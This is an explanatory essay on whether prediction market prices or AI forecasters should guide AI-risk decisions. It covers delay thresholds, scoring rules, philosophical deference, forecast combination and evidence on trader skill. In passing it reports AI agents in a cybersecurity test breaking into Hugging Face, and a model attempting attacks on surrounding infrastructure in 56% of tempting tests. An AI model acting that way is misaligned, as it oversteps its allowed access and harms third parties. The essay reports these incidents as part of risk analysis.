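# Prediction markets or a single strong AI forecaster as the guide to decisions about AI risk

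## The decision and the two sources of probability

People who make decisions about AI risk need probabilities for events that are rare, severe and often without precedent, and they could get them from a prediction market or an AI forecaster. A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders and commentators often read the price as the probability of the event, so 5 cents means 5%. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a set research procedure, that gives probabilities for future events. The case for the market is that it pools what many people know, and traders lose money when they are wrong. The case for the AI forecaster is that by mid-2026 the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on a standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's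 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, and they will attempt almost any question within minutes. Both sources have their shortest track records on the kinds of events that matter most for AI risk.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either release it now or hold it back for some months while engineers strengthen its safeguards. Holding it back costs $50 million. Releasing it now carries some probability *p* of a disaster that would cost $10 billion, and the delay would remove that risk. The expected loss from releasing now is *p* × $10 billion, and delay is the better bargain when that figure exceeds $50 million:

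*p* × $10 billion > $50 million, so *p* > 0.005, or 0.5%.

In general, the developer should delay if the probability of disaster exceeds the cost of delay divided by the loss, *C*/*L*. If the probability is 1%, releasing now has an expected loss of $100 million, twice the cost of waiting. If it is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 million, and waiting costs five times as much. Most people would call a disaster very unlikely at either probability, yet the developer should delay at 1% and release at 0.1%. Revising the probability from 1% to 3% would not change the decision.

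The rule assumes that the delay removes all of the risk. If it removes only a fraction *r*, the threshold rises to *C*/(*rL*), so a delay that halves the risk is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above 1%. The rule also treats a $10 billion loss as 200 times as bad as a $50 million one, but a company that the larger loss would bankrupt has reason to set its threshold lower. The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. If the developer would bear only $1 billion of the damage and other people the rest, its private threshold is 5%, ten times the social one.

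### Decisions of this kind in 2026

Several choices in 2026 resembled this one, though no AI company has faced one quite so clear-cut. After AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company admitted to "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors. It gave no probability for the harm these measures were meant to prevent.

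The second decision concerned Astra, a model then still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra and slowed the model's development, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the critical threshold and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The announcement reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. These figures are frequencies of behaviour under test conditions. The announcement does not give the other estimates needed to calculate *p*, which are how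 many attackers will try, how often the requests that slip through lead to real damage, and how much damage they cause.

OpenAI's procedure does not depend on a probability either. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured, evidence-based arguments about risk as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a document would be a natural place to state a probability.

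Anthropic made the third decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining (the first, very large stage of training) of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei cited the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei's essay describes the size of the risks in words, not numbers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". That does not help the developer with a 0.5% threshold, since 1% and 0.1% are both very small.

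The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written from outside the company, reported a model's estimate that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought this slightly too low. The estimate is relevant to *r*, how much the delay achieves, but does not give a value for *p*.

No AI company or government seems to have said publicly that a market price or an AI forecast informed a decision like these. The nearest precedent comes from Google DeepMind, which once used superforecasters (people whose forecasts have ranked among the most accurate over many resolved questions) to predict risks from one of its models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. With prediction markets, companies have mostly worried about leaks. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market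 Bets* describes firms hurrying to stop their employees from betting on confidential information.

### How a market produces a price

When one trader buys a contract at 20 cents, another trader in effect puts up the remaining 80 cents, and the exchange holds the dollar until the question resolves. The buyer collects the dollar if the event happened, and the other trader collects it if not.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a named developer reports a security breach by one of its models before July. Sellers are offering 500 contracts at 20 cents, 500 at 24, 500 at 28 and 500 at 32. A trader who has read the developer's technical reports closely puts the chance at 30%, which makes each contract worth 30 cents to them. They buy the first three lots for $100, $120 and $140, but not the fourth. They have spent $360 for an expected payout of 1,500 × $0.30 = $450, so their expected profit is $90.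 They make $1,140 if the breach is reported in time and lose the whole $360 otherwise. The last sale was at 28 cents and the cheapest remaining offer is 32, so by trying to profit, the trader has let anyone who looks at the market see a figure near their 30% estimate.

Public news enters the price in the same way, only faster. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a contract on whether xAI would release its model Grok 4 before the end of 2025. When Elon Musk announced on 27 June that the release would come just after 4 July, the price jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. Alur and colleagues treat the price as a probability, but note that this ignores transaction costs and margin requirements. A trader who must pay a fee and lock up money for a year will not bother to correct a small error in the price.

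A more basic difficulty for the developer is that there may be no market to consult. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. Whether one unreleased model will cause a $10 billion disaster is unlikely to be among them, so the developer would have to set up a market and attract traders to it.

### How an AI forecaster produces a probability

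AI forecasters imitate human forecasting. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock went on to collect and score thousands of forecasts. In later tournaments, a small group of volunteers, the superforecasters, kept beating both the crowd and the professionals. They tended to split a question into parts, look up how often similar things had happened, and revise their forecasts often. Alur and colleagues caution that skill in one domain may not carry over to another. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander.

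Alur and colleagues built their own system at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model receive the same question and work separately. Each one searches the news, uses what it finds to choose its next search, and finally writes out its reasoning and a probability. The drafts can differ widely, because one copy misses an important article and another starts from the wrong base rate (the past frequency of similar events). Averaging removes much of this noise, and the plain mean proved hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read all the drafts and choose the final number, its answer was less accurate than the mean because it gave outliers too much weight. They had more success with a supervisor model that looks for points on which the drafts disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and only then gives a probability.

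Other developers design their systems differently. Cassi, a company whose system led the ForecastBench table in the summer of 2026, has its software write sub-questions and search queries, then filter the results for relevance and recency, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Metaculus, a forecasting website, surveyed 39 developers who had entered its bot tournament and concluded that, once everybody uses a leading model, the surrounding software makes the larger difference.

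The last step, a statistical adjustment, needs the most scrutiny when forecasting rare events. Language models hedge towards 50%, and Alur and colleagues found that they gave forecasts of 60% where 85% would have been right. Their remedy is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form raises the odds to a power *a* greater than one, chosen to fit past results. If *a* is 1.5, a forecast of 60% has its odds raised from 1.5 to 1 to about 1.84 to 1, or 65%. A forecast of 1% has its odds changed from 1 to 99 to 1 to 985, or about 0.1%, which is enough by itself to change the developer's decision from "delay" to "release". Whether it should do so depends on whether the model hedges at 1% as it does at 60%, and fitting *a* to questions with middling probabilities cannot settle that.

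A single AI forecast costs very little. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's AI system for the chance that a philanthropic project would halve the rate of respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. The system used three subagents, cited 212 sources, and returned 7% after five minutes and $8 in credits. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. On the chance of a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, the two systems gave 1% and 2.2%. Those forecasts are reasonably close for such a question, but the developer's threshold could easily fall between them.

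The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that puts a fixed set of questions to four leading models and reports the median answer. In September 2026 the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The 2030 figure is just under 0.5%, but the break-even probability for preventing such a catastrophe is far lower than that, because the loss would be much greater than $10 billion. The models' forecasts also differ, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

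### How to score a forecaster

A single outcome cannot prove a 1% forecast wrong. Judging a forecaster takes a long run of resolved questions, those whose answers are now known. One sign of a good forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events given a 10% probability should happen one time in ten.

The Brier score is a broader measure of accuracy. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is also better. Under both scores, forecasters do best in expectation by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score, if the true chance is *t*, the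 expected score is *t*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *t*.

Suppose one of three events happens. An informed forecaster gave the three events probabilities of 80%, 10% and 20%, while another gave each the average frequency, one in three.

| Event | Outcome | Informed forecast | Brier | Log | Average forecast | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model released by June | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 33.3% | 0.44 | 1.10 |
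| Breach reported by June | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 33.3% | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Regulator blocks a release | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 33.3% | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Mean | | | 0.03 | 0.18 | | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Real gaps are much smaller than this. In one experiment by Alur and colleagues, letting the model search the news improved its Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114, which they consider a significant gain.

The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge for probabilities near 0 or 1. If a disaster strikes, a forecaster who had said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and one who had said 0.1% gets 0.998, which is nearly the same. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who had said zero gets an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score is therefore more sensitive when a decision depends on whether the probability is 1% or 0.1%.

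The second forecaster in the table gave every event a probability of one in three, and one in three occurred. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but lack resolution, which *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) describes, in its instructions to the model, as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 planned releases each carry a 1% chance of disaster and the other 900 each carry a 0.1% chance, for an average of 0.19%. A forecaster who gives 0.19% every time is calibrated, but a developer who follows that forecaster releases all 1,000 models immediately, including the 100 it should hold back under the rule.

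## What it takes to be justified in deferring to a forecast

Calibration is therefore not enough to justify deferring to a source, that is, adopting its probability as one's own when making a decision. A developer who puts the risk at 1% defers if it releases a model because an AI forecaster gives 0.1%. If it instead lowers its estimate to 0.6% and still delays the release, it has only taken the forecast into account. Philosophers have worked out fairly exact conditions for when deferring is justified, and statisticians have done the same for taking a forecast into account.

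### Experts and gurus

The simplest account of deference is a rule about conditional probability. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adapts a term from the philosopher Haim Gaifman and says that you treat an advisor as an expert if, for any proposition *H* and any set of probabilities *P′* the advisor might have,

*P*(*H* | advisor has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*).

If you treat a weather forecaster this way and learn that she gives rain 60%, you give it 60% too. You are trusting that she has all your information and more, and you are also trusting her judgment, which is how she forms opinions from that information. Either can fail without the other. She may have excellent data but misread it because she is drunk. Or she may reason perfectly but give rain 5% because she doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds.

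In the cloud-seeding case you should still use her opinion, but you should use the one she would hold if she knew what you know. Elga calls this treating her as a guru:

*P*(*H* | advisor has *P′*) = *P′*(*H* | *X*),

where *X* is your extra information.

A developer will often be in the cloud-seeder's position. Suppose an AI forecaster using public sources puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, and the developer's unpublished tests contain a result that is ten times as likely in a model that will cause a disaster as in one that won't. That result raises the odds of a disaster from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, and the developer should delay. With an AI forecaster, the developer can apply the guru rule almost literally, by adding the test results to the question and asking again. Nobody can do that with a market price, because the price reflects a private fact only when somebody who knows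 it trades.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable outside idealised cases. If your forecaster becomes confident that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, you should conclude that she has gone mad. You also shouldn't be certain that you can pick good advisors. Both points are sensible, but a developer could easily use them as an excuse to ignore any forecast it dislikes.

Elga's argument about disagreement between equals limits a developer's excuse for disregarding a forecast. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If you were entitled to be 70% sure of your own verdict in each disagreement, you could become almost certain that you were the better judge just by counting disagreements, without ever learning the results. That is absurd, so you have to assess how far to trust your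 friend without relying on the disputed reasoning. Your assessment can still depend on circumstances. If you thought beforehand that your friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements, then on a hot day you should be 80% confident that she is wrong. Similarly, a developer could write down, before asking for a forecast, the conditions under which it will disregard the answer.

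### Letting the source decide

The expert rule fails when a source is not certain that it deserves deference. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such a source modest. Suppose either *a* or *b* is true, and you think they are equally likely. The source gives *a* 90% if *a* is true and 20% if *b* is true. If you learn that the source gives *a* 90%, you can infer that *a* is true, so your probability should be 100%, not the 90% that the expert rule requires. The source's forecast is itself evidence that the source had not taken into account. Yet the source is closer to the truth than you are in either case, so it still seems to deserve deference.

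One repair, which Dorst and colleagues call New Reflection, is to adopt the probabilities the source would have if it learned that it was the expert. This is too lax, because it counts you as deferring to a source that gives only 20% to whichever of *a* and *b* is true. Such a source is very informative, since you could win every bet against it, but you would not want it choosing your bets.

Dorst and colleagues therefore start from the decision. You defer to a source, on their account, if you would rather give it power of attorney, letting its probabilities settle any decision you might face, than choose on your own probabilities as they stand. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

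*E*<sub>you</sub>(*X* | *E*<sub>source</sub>(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

Once you learn that the source's estimate is at least *t*, your own estimate is at least *t* too. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

Let *X* be the developer's net saving from a delay. The delay costs $50 million and saves $10 billion if a disaster would otherwise have happened, so the source's estimate of *X* is positive when its probability of disaster is above 0.5%. Under total trust, a developer who learns only that the source's probability is above 0.5% also expects delay to be the better choice, and one who learns only that it is below 0.5% expects the same of release. Following the source therefore looks at least as good to the developer as choosing delay or release in advance.

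Total trust is weaker than the expert rule even for a source with no doubts about itself, provided the deference covers only some questions. Dorst and colleagues describe four equally likely cases. In one, the source gives an event 100% and it happens. In another, it gives 0% and the event does not happen. In the remaining two, it gives 60% and the event happens once. When you see 60%, you should therefore believe 50%. You would still rather let the source decide than act on your starting probability of 50%, because its forecasts of 100% and 0% are always right. But you would do better still to see its forecast first and correct 60% to 50%. So a developer can be right to prefer a source's judgment to its own and still be able to improve on that judgment.

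Totally trusting a source about a quantity is equivalent to expecting its estimate to be at least as accurate as yours under every scoring rule that rewards honest reporting. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a shorter proof that covers all quantities at once. A better Brier score alone is not enough, as a small example from Dorst and colleagues shows. Suppose you give three outcomes 40%, 10% and 50%. If the third is going to happen, the source gives the same numbers as you, and otherwise it gives 90%, 10% and 0%. You should expect its Brier score to match or beat yours on every question about these outcomes. But when it gives the first outcome 90%, your probability for that outcome should be 80%, since it accounts for 40 of the 50 percentage points in which the source gives that forecast. If a bet on the first outcome is worth accepting only above 85%,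 you would decline it on your own. If you let the source decide, you would sometimes accept it, and lose money on average when you did.

### A source that is wrong about one class of event

Suppose an AI forecaster has answered 10,000 questions. It does very well on 9,900 of them, on topics such as elections and company results. The other 100 are about whether releasing a model with some new dangerous ability will lead to a disaster, and the forecaster puts the probability at 0.1% each time when the evidence supports 1%.

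The expert rule fails for those 100 questions, because someone who knows about the fault should believe 1% on seeing 0.1%. The guru rule holds if the forecaster only lacks the relevant test results, since supplying them fixes the problem. It fails if the forecaster already has the results and treats the new ability like all the old ones, since supplying them again changes nothing. Total trust fails too, because it requires the developer's estimate to be at most 0.1% on learning that the source's is at most 0.1%, and the developer's estimate is 1%. If the developer let this source decide on its behalf, the source would release all 100 models, at an expected loss of $100 million each, or $10 billion altogether. Delaying them all would cost $5 billion.

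The developer can still defer on the other 9,900 questions. Dorst and colleagues make the same point with the example of a weather forecaster whom you trust about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. They call this local deference and think most real deference is local.

In practice the developer will only suspect such a fault. Let *x* be its probability that the forecaster has one. After a forecast of 0.1%, the developer's own probability of disaster should be *x* × 1% + (1 − *x*) × 0.1%, which passes the 0.5% threshold when *x* is above about 44%. But if a faulty forecaster might be giving 0.1% to events that should get 5% rather than 1%, *x* need only be above about 8%. The developer therefore needs less suspicion to justify overruling a low forecast when the possible error is larger.

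An ordinary track record would hardly show the fault. Giving 0.1% to an event with a true chance of 1% adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the expected Brier score on each such question. Averaged over all 10,000 questions, the increase is less than a millionth. The improvement that Alur and colleagues got from news search was more than 10,000 times as large. Even the average logarithmic score would worsen by only about 0.00014.

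So the developer should not necessarily use the forecaster that is more accurate overall. Accuracy is an average over many questions, and the developer's one question may belong to a class where the other forecaster is more accurate. Elga's advice about hot weather, to rate an advisor for the conditions at hand whatever her overall ability, applies here.

Even when one forecast is better on exactly the right class of question, the inference has another gap, because the worse forecast may reflect information that the better one leaves out.

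### What a less accurate forecast can add

The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale the step from 0.1% to 1% equals the step from 50% to 91%, which suits a decision that depends on a tenfold difference in probability. Let *L* be the log-odds of the event given all the evidence. The better forecast, say the AI model's, is *L* + *e*₁, and the worse, say the market price, is *L* + *e*₂. Assume both are unbiased, so their errors average zero. The errors have standard deviations *a* and *b*, with *a* smaller than *b*, and correlation *r*.

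Put weight *w* on the model and 1 − *w* on the price. The variance of the combined error is

*V* = *w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)²*b*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rab*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

*w* = (*b*² − *rab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*),

and the price gets the remainder,

1 − *w* = *a*(*a* − *rb*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*).

With these weights, the combined forecast has an error variance of *a*²*b*²(1 − *r*²) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*). If *a*, *b* and *r* are known, this is never larger than the error variance of the better forecast alone. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of this literature, traces the method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger.

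The price should get zero weight only when *r* = *a*/*b*. This would happen if, for example, traders copied the model's forecast and added unrelated random errors. At any lower correlation, the price should get some positive weight, no matter how much less accurate it is than the model. At a higher correlation, its weight should be negative, which means that the best estimate lies beyond the model's forecast, on the side away from the price.

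If *a* = 1, *b* = 1.2 and *r* = 0.6, the price has errors 20% larger than the model's and shares many of its mistakes. The denominator is 1 + 1.44 − 1.44 = 1, so the model's weight is 1.44 − 0.72 = 0.72 and the price's is 0.28. The combined forecast has an error variance of 1.44 × 0.64 = 0.92, about 8% lower than the model's variance of 1. The correlation would have to reach 0.83 before the developer could ignore the price without losing accuracy. Alur and colleagues found gains from this kind of combination when they mixed their own system's forecasts with market prices. Combining two AI models may help less, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

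The weights can change the decision even when they reduce variance by only 8%. If the model gives 1% and the price 0.1%, the weighted combination is 0.53% and the developer should delay. If the two numbers are swapped, it is 0.19% and the developer should release. The scale used for averaging can also change the decision. A plain average of 1% and 0.1% is 0.55%, which is above the threshold, whereas averaging their log-odds gives 0.32%, which is below it. Neither average is neutral, because each depends on an assumption about how the errors behave.

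The developer has to estimate *a*, *b* and *r* from past forecasts. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that if the weight is uncertain and independent of the forecasts being combined, the variance of the combined forecast grows by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. In the example, the variance of the difference is 1, so an error of about 0.28 in the weight eliminates the entire gain. If the developer could see the true log-odds after each question, a regression on about a dozen questions would reduce the error to that level. But the developer sees only a yes-or-no outcome, which for disasters is nearly always no.

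This helps explain the puzzle in the title, that simple averages keep beating weights that look optimal in theory. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still treats it as an open problem. Equal weights would reduce the variance in the example to 0.97, which keeps some of the benefit without estimating any weights. But with the same correlation, the plain average does worse than the model alone once *b* exceeds about 1.23.

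The formula also assumes that both forecasts are unbiased. If the model's forecast and the market price both tend to be too low for unlikely disasters, any weighted average of them will tend to be too low as well.

### The two arguments

The case for deferring to the AI model can now be set out so that each step is open to challenge.

1. On questions that have resolved, the model's forecasts are at least as accurate as market prices.
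2. The model's forecast already reflects whatever information the price contains.
3. The model's accuracy carries over to rare catastrophes.
4. Nobody is bending the model's forecast.
5. The forecast answers the question on which the decision turns.

Therefore the developer should adopt the model's probability.

The case for deferring to the market runs differently.

1. Skilled traders set the price.
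2. The price can be read as a probability even when it is low.
3. Skilled traders have reason to trade on catastrophes.
4. Nobody is bending the price.
5. The contract answers the question on which the decision turns.

Therefore the developer should adopt the price as its probability.

The argument for deferring to the model depends on its track record. Greater accuracy alone would justify only giving the model a larger weight, 0.72 in the example. Giving the price no weight also requires the claim that the model's forecast already reflects the price. That claim is plausible if the model can look up the price before answering, but less so if traders know things they have not published. The argument depends most on the claim about rare catastrophes, because that claim rules out the fault in the previous example, where the forecaster did very well on nearly everything but was wrong by a factor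 of ten on the questions that mattered.

The argument for the market relies on incentives rather than a comparison with the model. If skilled traders set the price and have enough incentive to trade, any of them can buy an AI forecast for a few dollars, as Astral Codex Ten did, and trade until the price reflects it. A market could then deserve deference without any record on catastrophes. But if the profit is too small to attract those traders, the argument gives the developer no reason to think the price reflects the model's forecast or any other useful information.

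Both arguments hold only if the forecast is about the right event. The developer needs the probability of a $10 billion disaster *if it releases now*. A contract on whether such a disaster will happen by July can give a different probability, because traders may expect the developer to delay. If they think that an immediate release has a 20% chance of happening and would carry a 1% risk, and that a delayed release would carry none, an accurate price is 0.2 cents on a $1 contract. A developer who took 0.2% as the risk of releasing now would go ahead, when the right figure is 1%.

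Neither argument covers what only the developer knows. If all five premises hold, the developer gets the best probability available to outsiders, but it should still adjust that probability for its unpublished tests, as the cloud-seeder does.

The two conclusions conflict whenever the numbers differ. If the model gives 0.1% and the price is 1 cent, the developer cannot adopt both, so at least one of the ten premises must be false. Finding a false premise in one argument does not show that the other is sound, since both can fail on the same question.

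## Who makes market prices accurate, and whether their skill lasts

The argument for the market begins with the claim that skilled traders set the price, even if most traders are not skilled. Suppose a candidate's supporters buy contracts out of loyalty and push the price from 50 to 60 cents. A single trader with enough money who puts the candidate's chance of winning at 50% can profit by selling to them until the price is back at about 50 cents.

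Under the marginal-trader hypothesis, the average trader has the usual biases, and a few active, unbiased traders correct the price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) traces the hypothesis to a 1992 study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange where a narrow group of traders produced accurate prices.

### Whether the crowd's make-up moves the price

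Crane and Strumpf tested the idea using anonymised records from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, of $338 million of purchases in its election markets in the month before the 2024 vote. Prediction markets that autumn put Donald Trump's chances 5 to 10 points higher than the leading poll-based models, and critics blamed the kind of people who trade. The critics were right that the traders were unlike voters, since 86% were men and half were under 30. But the money came mainly from Democratic areas, which voted only 28% Republican, and 60% of it still went to Republican positions.

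Politics affected people who traded rarely. Those who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, Crane and Strumpf found no relation between their positions and the politics of their home area, as the hypothesis predicts.

Their evidence that the resulting prices were accurate is weaker than it looks. In the national race, four markets without tight betting limits had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models. But there was only one national outcome, and anyone who gave Trump 58% every day would have scored 0.176. The markets scored better mostly because they leaned towards Trump and Trump won. The state and Senate races add more outcomes, though polling errors in different states tend to go in the same direction.

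The developer should pay more attention to the cases where the mechanism failed. PredictIt, an exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219 in 2024, worse than the uncapped markets. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%. Crane and Strumpf attribute this to the cap, which they say kept profit-seeking traders too small to set the price. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the 2024 election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total. The market scored 0.241 on those races, worse than the 0.192 of the FiveThirtyEight website's model. A new contract on whether one AI model will cause a disaster would probably be more like a House district contract than a presidential one.

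### Separating skill from luck

The best evidence on who the skilled traders are comes from Polymarket, the largest prediction market by volume. It settles trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can reconstruct every account's history. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1% of accounts are responsible for 79.2% of the money traded. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examined 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of the profits. Neither figure proves that skill exists, since a few people also take most of the winnings in a lottery.

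*Prediction Market Accuracy*, a 2026 working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, tries to separate traders' skill from luck. According to The Jerusalem Post, it covers 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. Nechepurenko (2026) describes the method more fully in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*.

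1. Take everything an account has traded, and keep the events, markets, contract sizes, prices and times as they were.
2. For each event, choose at random whether to reverse the account's trades. Reversing them turns purchases into sales, so a $70 profit becomes a $70 loss.
3. Add up the profit over all events.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and see how often the random histories do as well as the real one. If they do so less than 5% of the time, the account counts as skilled.

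If an account bets the same amount on ten events, always at 50 cents, and is right eight times, it counts as lucky, because 5.5% of random histories do at least as well. If it is right nine times, it counts as skilled, because only 1.1% do. An account with only four such bets can never pass, because even a perfect record turns up by chance one time in sixteen. Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore required at least ten events, which also excludes anyone who opens an account to trade on a single secret. An account that made $100,000 on one event and lost a little on nine others fails too, since about half the random histories also include the $100,000 win. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark.

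All of an event's trades have to be reversed together because buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" are effectively the same bet. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) ran simulations in which they knew which accounts had skill. When their test ignored links between bets, 12.5% to 39.4% of the accounts it identified as skilled had no skill. When it allowed for those links and applied a strict correction for testing many accounts at once, the share fell below 1%.

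Gómez-Cram and colleagues sorted the accounts into five groups.

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of all gains |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | More than 30%, together with market makers |
| Market makers | 0.1% | (included above) |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | About 69% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | None |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | None |

The 3.14% is 54,477 accounts as a share of all accounts, including those with too few events to pass. The share among accounts with at least ten events must be higher. The 3.14% is also hard to interpret by itself, because about 5% of accounts that bet at random would pass a test with a 5% cut-off.

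The stronger evidence comes from a repeated test, in which Gómez-Cram and colleagues classified accounts on some of their events and then tested them again on the rest. Of the accounts that counted as skilled the first time, 44% did so again, compared with about 5% expected from luck alone. Skilled accounts' trades also predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. Gómez-Cram concludes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that an informed minority makes prices accurate, while the majority generate most of the volume without improving accuracy.

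As Nechepurenko describes it, though, the test may be too generous to people who buy favourites. Suppose a trader buys one contract at 95 cents in each of ten unrelated events, all fairly priced. The trader has no edge, but there is a 60% chance that all ten contracts pay out, for a total profit of 50 cents. Reversing any of the trades would lower that profit, so only one random history in 1,024 does as well, and the test counts the trader as skilled. The trader would also have a good chance of passing again on the held-out events. The distortion shrinks as the history lengthens and some of the favourites lose. But the habit is common. Of 587 promising accounts whose purchase prices Jia and Sun could classify, 40% preferred to buy at high prices. One remedy is the Poisson-binomial test, used by Jia and Sun, which gives each bet its own chance of winning. Buying fairly priced favourites would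 not help anyone predict the next price change, so it probably does not explain all of the result.

### Whether the skill lasts

The 44% figure shows that many good records were not luck, but it does not show that the skill lasts, because Gómez-Cram and colleagues chose the held-out events at random, not from a later period. Someone who understood the 2024 election unusually well and has been guessing ever since would have 2024 events in both halves of the data and could look skilled in both. The usual comparison is with mutual-fund managers, of whom only about 10% remain skilled in published studies, but those studies normally follow managers into later years, which is a harder test.

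Studies that look at later periods find less evidence of skill. Akey and colleagues report that monthly performance on Polymarket is modestly persistent, but say this may reflect sample selection rather than skill. For example, if accounts that do badly stop trading, the remaining accounts are not a fair sample.

Jia and Sun looked at shorter periods, testing whether a profit in one week predicted a profit in the next for 1,101 accounts that had previously done well. The odds of a profit were 2.63 times higher after a profitable week. When they tested their prediction rule on later weeks, knowing whether the previous week had been profitable improved the Brier score from 0.2493 to 0.2306. After they removed cases in which the account had made exactly zero the week before, the improvement was only from 0.2480 to 0.2459. Many of the removed cases were probably dormant accounts. An account that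 does nothing for two weeks counts as unprofitable in both, which makes results look persistent even if no one has skill.

These results cover only a few weeks or months, and even a good trader has bad months, so they do not prove that the skill Gómez-Cram and colleagues found fades. But nobody has shown a large group of Polymarket traders keeping their edge from one year to the next.

### Profit is not forecasting skill

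All these tests measure profit, which a trader can earn without forecasting anything. A market maker might offer to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52. If one trader sells to the market maker at 48 and another buys at 52, the market maker earns 4 cents whatever the outcome. An arbitrageur looks for prices that cannot all be right. If exactly one of three candidates must win and their contracts cost 30, 30 and 35 cents, buying all three costs 95 cents and pays $1. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) found one Polymarket user who had made about $2.0 million from arbitrage.

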